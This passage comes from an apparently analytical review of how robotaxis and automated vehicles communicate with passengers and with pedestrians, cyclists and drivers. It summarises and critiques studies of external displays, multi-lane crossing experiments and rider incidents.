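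That sentence fits almost any interaction between several road users, so it doesn't explain any particular one. It leaves out who is involved and how long the wait will be, and riders asked for both. One wanted to hear what was happening ahead, why the car was responding as it did and how many minutes it would be before the car could move. Another said that the car braked hard without any spoken or written message. Most wanted explanations only when something unusual happened, though at least one also wanted them for lane changes and acceleration.

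These requests seem to conflict with the conclusion that passengers need "what" rather than "why". The two findings are compatible if constantly showing what the car detects is enough for an ordinary ride, and a reason becomes important once the car does something strange. Deng and He also cite an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which detailed written explanations helped keep passengers' sense of safety stable during incidents.

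On one of the researchers' own rides, the car drove so slowly that the passenger panicked and wanted to get out, but she couldn't see an emergency button. She eventually found a phone icon on the screen, and a remote safety driver stopped the car. Nobody explained what had gone wrong, either then or later.

Interviews with 18 volunteers, all aged 19 to 29, are too few to establish how often any of this happens. The wording of the messages is also approximate, because Deng and He translated the interviews from Chinese with Google Translate and then edited the translations. A message that sounds curt in English may have been less curt on the screen.

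### Stalled cars and sleeping riders

In the news report *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, Hively (2026) reports that riders have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes. Elliot Slade was riding along Highway 101 towards San Francisco when his Waymo entered a construction zone. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), the car went through the cones and sped up, and police followed it.

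On 4 July, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. As the crowd tried to leave, Waymo's cars blocked intersections, and some people were stuck behind them for over three hours (Small, 2026, *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*). At least two of the cars drove over exploding fireworks. One of them, with Rose Peterson inside, then stalled at the next intersection.

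The main problem in both cases was how the cars drove, and better explanations would have done little about that. If the software failed to recognise that the car was driving through a closed lane, it could not have announced it. In the crowd, no screen could have listed everyone who was in the way. Passengers there needed to know that the car was stuck, whether help was coming and whether it was safe to get out.

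Screens cannot inform riders who have fallen asleep. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep on a late-night Waymo ride in Los Angeles in 2025. A remote assistant tried to wake him through the car's speakers, then called the emergency services. He woke when firefighters opened the door, nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended, according to Slashdot's *Dozens of Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic Calls*, which quotes a Bloomberg report. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports that Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, or about one every three days.

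Reports of sleeping riders don't prove that passengers trust the cars, nor do reports of frightened riders prove that passengers need explanations. SFist (2026), citing a CNN investigation, notes that responders sometimes found the sleeping passengers intoxicated, and drunk people also fall asleep in ordinary taxis. Journalists also report the rides that go wrong, and with nearly 4,000 cars on the road, even rare faults will regularly produce stories. Without the number of ordinary rides, we can't calculate how often such cases occur. The cases also can't show whether a different display would have changed how anyone felt, because nobody took the same ride with another screen.

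Paying passengers meet situations that the experiments left out. Philip Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety, advises riders to expect the cars to "sometimes do inexplicably weird things", as quoted in The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*. The article also reports that Tesla's safety monitors sometimes take the wheel when a robotaxi can't merge back into traffic. Merging depends on several drivers at once, and a passenger in that car can ask the monitor about it.

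### What the rules require

The new UN rules call for user guidance, which is not yet binding. This guidance could warn passengers that the car may wait a long time at busy junctions, but it would not identify the cyclist the car is waiting for at a given moment.

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and Jirotka (2025) argue that automated vehicles should explain their decisions to meet transparency rules such as Article 12 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office. Article 12 deals with how organisations inform people about the use of their personal data, so it matters for the cameras that film robotaxi passengers but is a weak basis for a duty to explain why the car has stopped. The Information Commissioner's Office is also a data-protection regulator, and its guidance is not law.

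Deng and He's overview of national rules mostly covers permission to operate. Germany allows automated vehicles in specified areas, the UK's 2024 act sets up a system of authorisation and liability, and Chinese cities issue their own permits. In the United States, the federal government sets vehicle safety standards, while states regulate testing and passenger services.

The most pressing recent demand from an American regulator concerned people outside the cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration gave companies until the end of July 2026 to stop their vehicles from interfering with emergency workers. According to The Next Web, the problems were still unsolved when the deadline passed.

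## Displays for people outside the vehicle in multi-lane traffic

People outside an automated vehicle have to decide whether to walk, ride or drive across its path, often without a driver whose eyes and hands they can watch. Designers have proposed external displays, also called external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs), to replace those cues. A pedestrian who misreads one may step in front of a moving car, which is more serious than a passenger misunderstanding why the car is waiting.

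*Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviews 620 publications. Lights are the most common design, closely followed by screens. Other designs use animated eyes, sounds or pictures projected onto the road. Few of these designs have reached real streets. Waymo has tried a display in its cars' roof domes, and Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lamps that show when a car is driving itself. Most of the automated vehicles documented in China appear to have no dedicated external display.

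### What the displays signal and to whom

External displays can signal several things:

- the automation status, as the turquoise lamps do;
- what the vehicle is doing or intends to do, such as the word "Braking" or a pulsing light that means it will yield;
- an instruction to other people, such as "Walk".

An instruction is the easiest of these messages to act on, but it depends most on the right person reading it. Bazilinskyy, Walker and colleagues point out in *Quo-Vadis Multi-Agent Automotive Research?* (2025) that "Walk" is ambiguous when several pedestrians can see it. Cyclists may follow it too. "Braking" is true for everyone who reads it, but they still have to guess whom the car is braking for.

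Researchers have tried to make it clearer whom a signal is for. *Designing Wearable Augmented Reality Concepts to Support Scalability in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) describes a disc-shaped display, visible from all sides, that uses eyes and dots to acknowledge several pedestrians or groups. Another option is to send the message to a pedestrian's own phone or glasses, where only that person sees it. But in an earlier experiment, many participants found a combination of signals on the car, the street and a phone slow and confusing.

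Little research deals with this problem. Of the 563 publications that focus on external displays, Tran and colleagues count 43 on scenes with several pedestrians or vehicles and 13 on addressing particular people. One reason is that such studies are hard to run. Bazilinskyy and colleagues' questionnaire had 19 respondents, mostly academics, and about three-quarters of them named complexity as a barrier.

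### Two lanes of automated vehicles

In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when pedestrians see displays in two lanes. They put 45 people aged 20 to 28 in a virtual street without traffic lights and tracked their eye movements. Each person had to cross two lanes of automated vehicles travelling at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart.

The vehicles in each lane either had no display, showed a status message ("Driving" or "Braking"), or showed an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop"), which gave nine combinations across the two lanes. Participants met each combination twice, once when only the near lane yielded and once when only the far lane did, for 18 crossings.

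In the following table, the safety margin is the time from when the pedestrian leaves a vehicle's path in the near lane to when the vehicle arrives there. The workload figures are the paper's regression results for the NASA-TLX questionnaire, converted into percentages. Ranges span the results for the different kinds of message.

| Lanes with displays | Wait before crossing | Workload compared with no displays | Share of looking time spent on far-lane vehicles | Safety margin in the near lane |
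|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.7 s | – | 17% | 2.6 s |
| Near lane only | 7.6–8.9 s | 30–36% lower | 18–19% | 1.7–1.8 s |
| Far lane only | 9.1–9.5 s | 17–24% lower | 27–34% | about 2.0 s |
| Both | 13.4–15.0 s | 10–16% higher | 27–34% | 1.2–1.9 s |

Displays in one lane made the decision quicker and easier, but displays in both lanes made people wait longer than they did with none. It is less certain that displays in both lanes increased workload, because Ye and colleagues didn't directly compare workload with both displays to workload with none. They show only that using both displays together doesn't combine the benefits of each alone.

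One lane always yielded while the other did not, so when there were two displays, they always conflicted. A pedestrian might see "Walk" in one lane and "Stop" in the other. The experiment therefore shows that conflicting displays slow people down, but it did not test whether two displays that agree would do the same.

Ye and colleagues treat attention to the far lane as distraction, which is only partly fair because someone about to cross both lanes needs to check both. People who spent more of their looking time on far-lane vehicles did have serious conflicts (margins of less than 1.5 seconds) in the near lane more often. But people who looked more at the far-lane displays had fewer serious conflicts in the far lane.

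More worryingly, safety margins were widest without any displays, even though displays in a single lane made people feel that crossing was easier. A pedestrian who decides three or four seconds sooner may do so by checking traffic less.

### Following a signal from the wrong lane

The greatest danger is that a pedestrian sees "Walk" on a vehicle in the far lane and steps in front of one in the near lane that isn't stopping. Ye and colleagues looked for signs of this in the crossings where only the far lane yielded. They classed pedestrians as misled if they both waited and looked at the near-lane vehicles for less time than set thresholds, which came from similar crossings without far-lane displays. The percentages of people misled were:

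| Display on the near-lane vehicles, which don't stop | Far lane shows "Braking" | Far lane shows "Walk" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 53% |
| "Driving" | 7% | 9% |
| "Stop" | 11% | 47% |

"Walk" misled far more people than "Braking" did, except when the near-lane vehicles showed "Driving". An instruction like "Walk" is easy to follow, even where it doesn't apply. "Braking" describes the vehicle displaying it, so a pedestrian has less reason to apply it to another vehicle.

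When vehicles in the near lane yielded and showed "Walk", but vehicles in the far lane had no displays and didn't stop, 42 per cent of people seemed to check the far lane too little. The share was 16 per cent when the near-lane vehicles showed "Braking" instead. Adding displays to the far-lane vehicles cut the share to 4 per cent for "Walk" but raised it to about 30 per cent for "Braking", so giving every vehicle a display doesn't reliably prevent this error.

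These percentages are uncertain because nobody asked the pedestrians what they had believed, and someone who spotted a safe gap early would also wait and look only briefly. The 47 per cent for "Stop" and "Walk" together is especially odd, since people waited 13.6 seconds on average when both lanes showed instructions, longer than without displays. But the difference between "Walk" and "Braking" when the near lane has no display is large enough to take seriously. That combination would also be common on real streets, because cars without displays will share the road with automated vehicles for many years.

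One possible remedy is to coordinate the vehicles' signals. Tran, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this in virtual reality with 32 people crossing a two-lane road. With unconnected displays, each automated vehicle projected a green zebra crossing onto the road once it had stopped, regardless of the traffic in the next lane. With connected displays, a single vehicle projected a crossing for both lanes, which was red at first and turned green only when both lanes were safe to cross.

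People felt safer with the connected displays and crossed more cautiously, but the red crossing confused some of them and made them uncomfortable. The red was supposed to mean "proceed with extra care", but on a road it usually means stop. The system also needs to know what human-driven cars will do. To imitate a system with a weak connection, the researchers kept the crossing red in one scene even though the gaps in the far lane were long enough to cross.

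### Bystanders and people who cross the path

In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) had 40 people play a pedestrian, a cyclist and a driver in virtual reality. The automated vehicle always yielded, and in half the scenes a cyan light band around its outside blinked to signal this.

The researchers separated two ways in which other people can complicate a scene. Visual noise consists of bystanders, such as pedestrians standing on the pavement, whose paths don't cross the participant's. Interference comes from someone whose path does. Each role had its own scene:

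| Role | Task | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Cross a two-lane road after an automated vehicle stops in the near lane | A cyclist rides across the pedestrian's path |
| Cyclist | Ride straight on while automated vehicles turn right across the cycle path | Pedestrians cross the street ahead |
| Driver | Turn left at an unmarked junction where three vehicles are each supposed to wait for another | Cyclists cross the driver's path |

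Averaged over all the scenes, the light band improved every rating:

| Average rating | Without the light band | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.24 | 7.81 |
| Perceived safety (−3 to 3) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| Understandability (1 to 5) | 3.11 | 3.93 |

These benefits did not differ significantly between the three roles, but the light band's effect on behaviour did. Drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner with the light band, while cyclists entered theirs 1.4 seconds later. Pedestrians stepped into the road at about the same time with or without it. The cyclists had priority, so they may have waited for a signal they didn't need. Some participants complained that the signal came too late, and Colley and colleagues recommend showing it three to five seconds before the vehicle arrives.

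Pedestrians changed their behaviour when a cyclist crossed their path, but not when there were only bystanders. They waited 18.1 seconds with the cyclist, compared with 13.4 seconds with only bystanders and 14.4 seconds when nobody else was there.

Colley and colleagues found no significant sign that bystanders or interference reduced the light band's benefits, except in the usability ratings, where the pattern also depended on the role. They conclude that one design can serve all three groups, but the study's instructions limit this conclusion. They state that participants did not learn the light band's meaning in advance, yet the introductory text in the appendix explains that the strip will blink "as soon as the vehicle intends to let you cross", which reveals both what the signal means and whom it addresses. On a real street, the pedestrian and the cyclist who crosses in front of them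 could each think the light was for them.

### Why the two experiments differ

Colley and colleagues found that an external display lowered mental demand even in scenes with several road users, whereas Ye and colleagues found that displays in two lanes probably raised it. These results are compatible because automated vehicles drove only in the near lane in the pedestrian scene of *eHMI for All*, so no display in the far lane could contradict the light band. Workload also fell in the most similar condition of the two-lane experiment, which had displays only in the near lane.

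Conflicting signals, rather than the number of road users, therefore seem to make crossing harder. Neither experiment tested this directly. A direct test would vary the number of road users and the number of displays separately.

The experiments also measured success differently. *eHMI for All* reports no safety margins, although cars in the far lane did not stop for the pedestrian. Its participants felt safer with the display, but people might also feel safer when they check the far lane less. In the two-lane experiment, displays in one lane lowered workload but also narrowed the safety margin.

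Both experiments tested young adults in virtual reality, where a mistake doesn't hurt. Children and older people may judge the same signals differently.

### Messages inside and outside on a narrow road

A message on a driver's own dashboard makes clear who it is for, but it creates another problem. In *An AV-MV negotiation method based on synchronous prompt information*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) studied a road that parked cars had narrowed to a single lane. A human driver meets two oncoming vehicles. The first drives straight through and partly hides the second, which is automated and may or may not yield.

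The automated vehicle could project its intention onto the road, send it by radio to another driver's dashboard, or do both at once. A red oval meant it was stopping, and a green arrow meant it was continuing. Drivers can tell which vehicle projected a message onto the road but not whom the message is for, and another vehicle can block their view of it. A dashboard message is clearly for the driver who receives it, but the driver has to work out which oncoming vehicle sent it.

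Twenty-four people watched six-second videos from the driver's seat. At the end, they chose the method they liked most:

| Preferred method | When the automated vehicle yields | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard only | 8% | 8% |
| Road only | 33% | 17% |
| Both together | 58% | 75% |

The ratings support the combination less strongly. When the automated vehicle yielded, people rated the combined message as clearer than the dashboard message alone, but not significantly clearer than the projection alone. The dashboard message therefore added little clarity, although people liked having it.

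Li, Liu and Deml found the opposite in an earlier study with only one oncoming vehicle, *HMI-based Communication Methods for Negotiation*. Their 50 participants rated a message inside the car as more effective than a light on the automated vehicle or the two together, though the other seven ratings did not differ significantly. This makes sense if the problem with an inside message is that people cannot tell which vehicle sent it, because the sender is clear when there is only one oncoming vehicle. But the symbols also changed between the studies. Green meant that the automated vehicle was yielding in the earlier study and that it was not yielding in the later one, so the number of vehicles may not explain the difference.

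### Communicating by movement

Some researchers doubt that vehicles need external displays, and *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) sets out their case. They argue that pedestrians decide when to cross mainly from a vehicle's speed, distance and motion, so a display is not needed to make up for the missing driver. Displays also shorten a crossing by only about one second, which may not justify their cost. Road tests with hidden drivers support this view, since pedestrians largely interpreted those cars' movements as they would any other car's.

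An automated vehicle can make its movement easier to read by slowing early and stopping short. A car travelling at 30 km/h that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 35 metres and about eight seconds to stop. At 3 metres per second squared, it needs only 12 metres and less than three seconds. The earlier, gentler braking gives a pedestrian more than five extra seconds to notice that the car is slowing. If the car then stops well before the crossing, the gap shows which path it is leaving free for anyone to use. The two-lane experiment also partly supports the sceptics, because people kept the widest safety margin when they had only movement to go by.

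The case for displays is strongest when movement is ambiguous or hidden. Colley and colleagues argue that a car that starts to slow may be yielding, being cautious or unsure what to do. On the narrow road, the leading vehicle partly hid the automated one. At the unmarked junction, the traffic rules required every vehicle to wait, so there was little movement to interpret. The light band saved drivers 1.3 seconds there, which is close to the saving that sceptics consider too small. It also made the situation feel safer and clearer.

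A vehicle's movement also informs people only if they notice it. In *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026), a study with deaf and hard-of-hearing people, 24 participants mainly used the explicit signals to decide when to cross, and only 3 relied on the vehicle's movement alone. This shows that people use a display when there is one, but not that they would cross less safely without it. According to the paper, pedestrians can cross by reading movement alone, but displays attract their attention and help most while a vehicle is slowing down.

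A display doesn't resolve every standoff. If the two robotaxis that stopped for each other in Deng and He's interviews had both shown "yielding", each would have given the other's software or passenger one more reason to wait, when one of the cars had to move.

### What applies to passengers

Passengers don't have to step in front of vehicles, so the safety margins, waiting times and rates of misled pedestrians don't apply to them. Supervising drivers are more like pedestrians, because a display that makes them feel sure too early could also make them check less. Passengers can still put a cyclist at risk when they open a door to get out. A message such as "Safe to exit" would have the same weakness as "Walk" if it accounted for traffic on only one side of the car.

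The narrow-road study is more useful for passenger displays. A message on a seat-back screen is clearly for the passenger, but when there are several oncoming cars, the screen also needs to show which one the message refers to.

The two-lane experiment suggests that separate messages become a burden when people have to combine them. Passengers may face a similar task when a display shows a separate arrow for each road user, though this needs testing with passengers. But a passenger display gets all its information from one car, whereas signals in two lanes come from different vehicles that may not be connected. The car has already combined its predictions into a decision to wait or go, so its display can show that single decision instead of leaving the passenger to work it out from the arrows.
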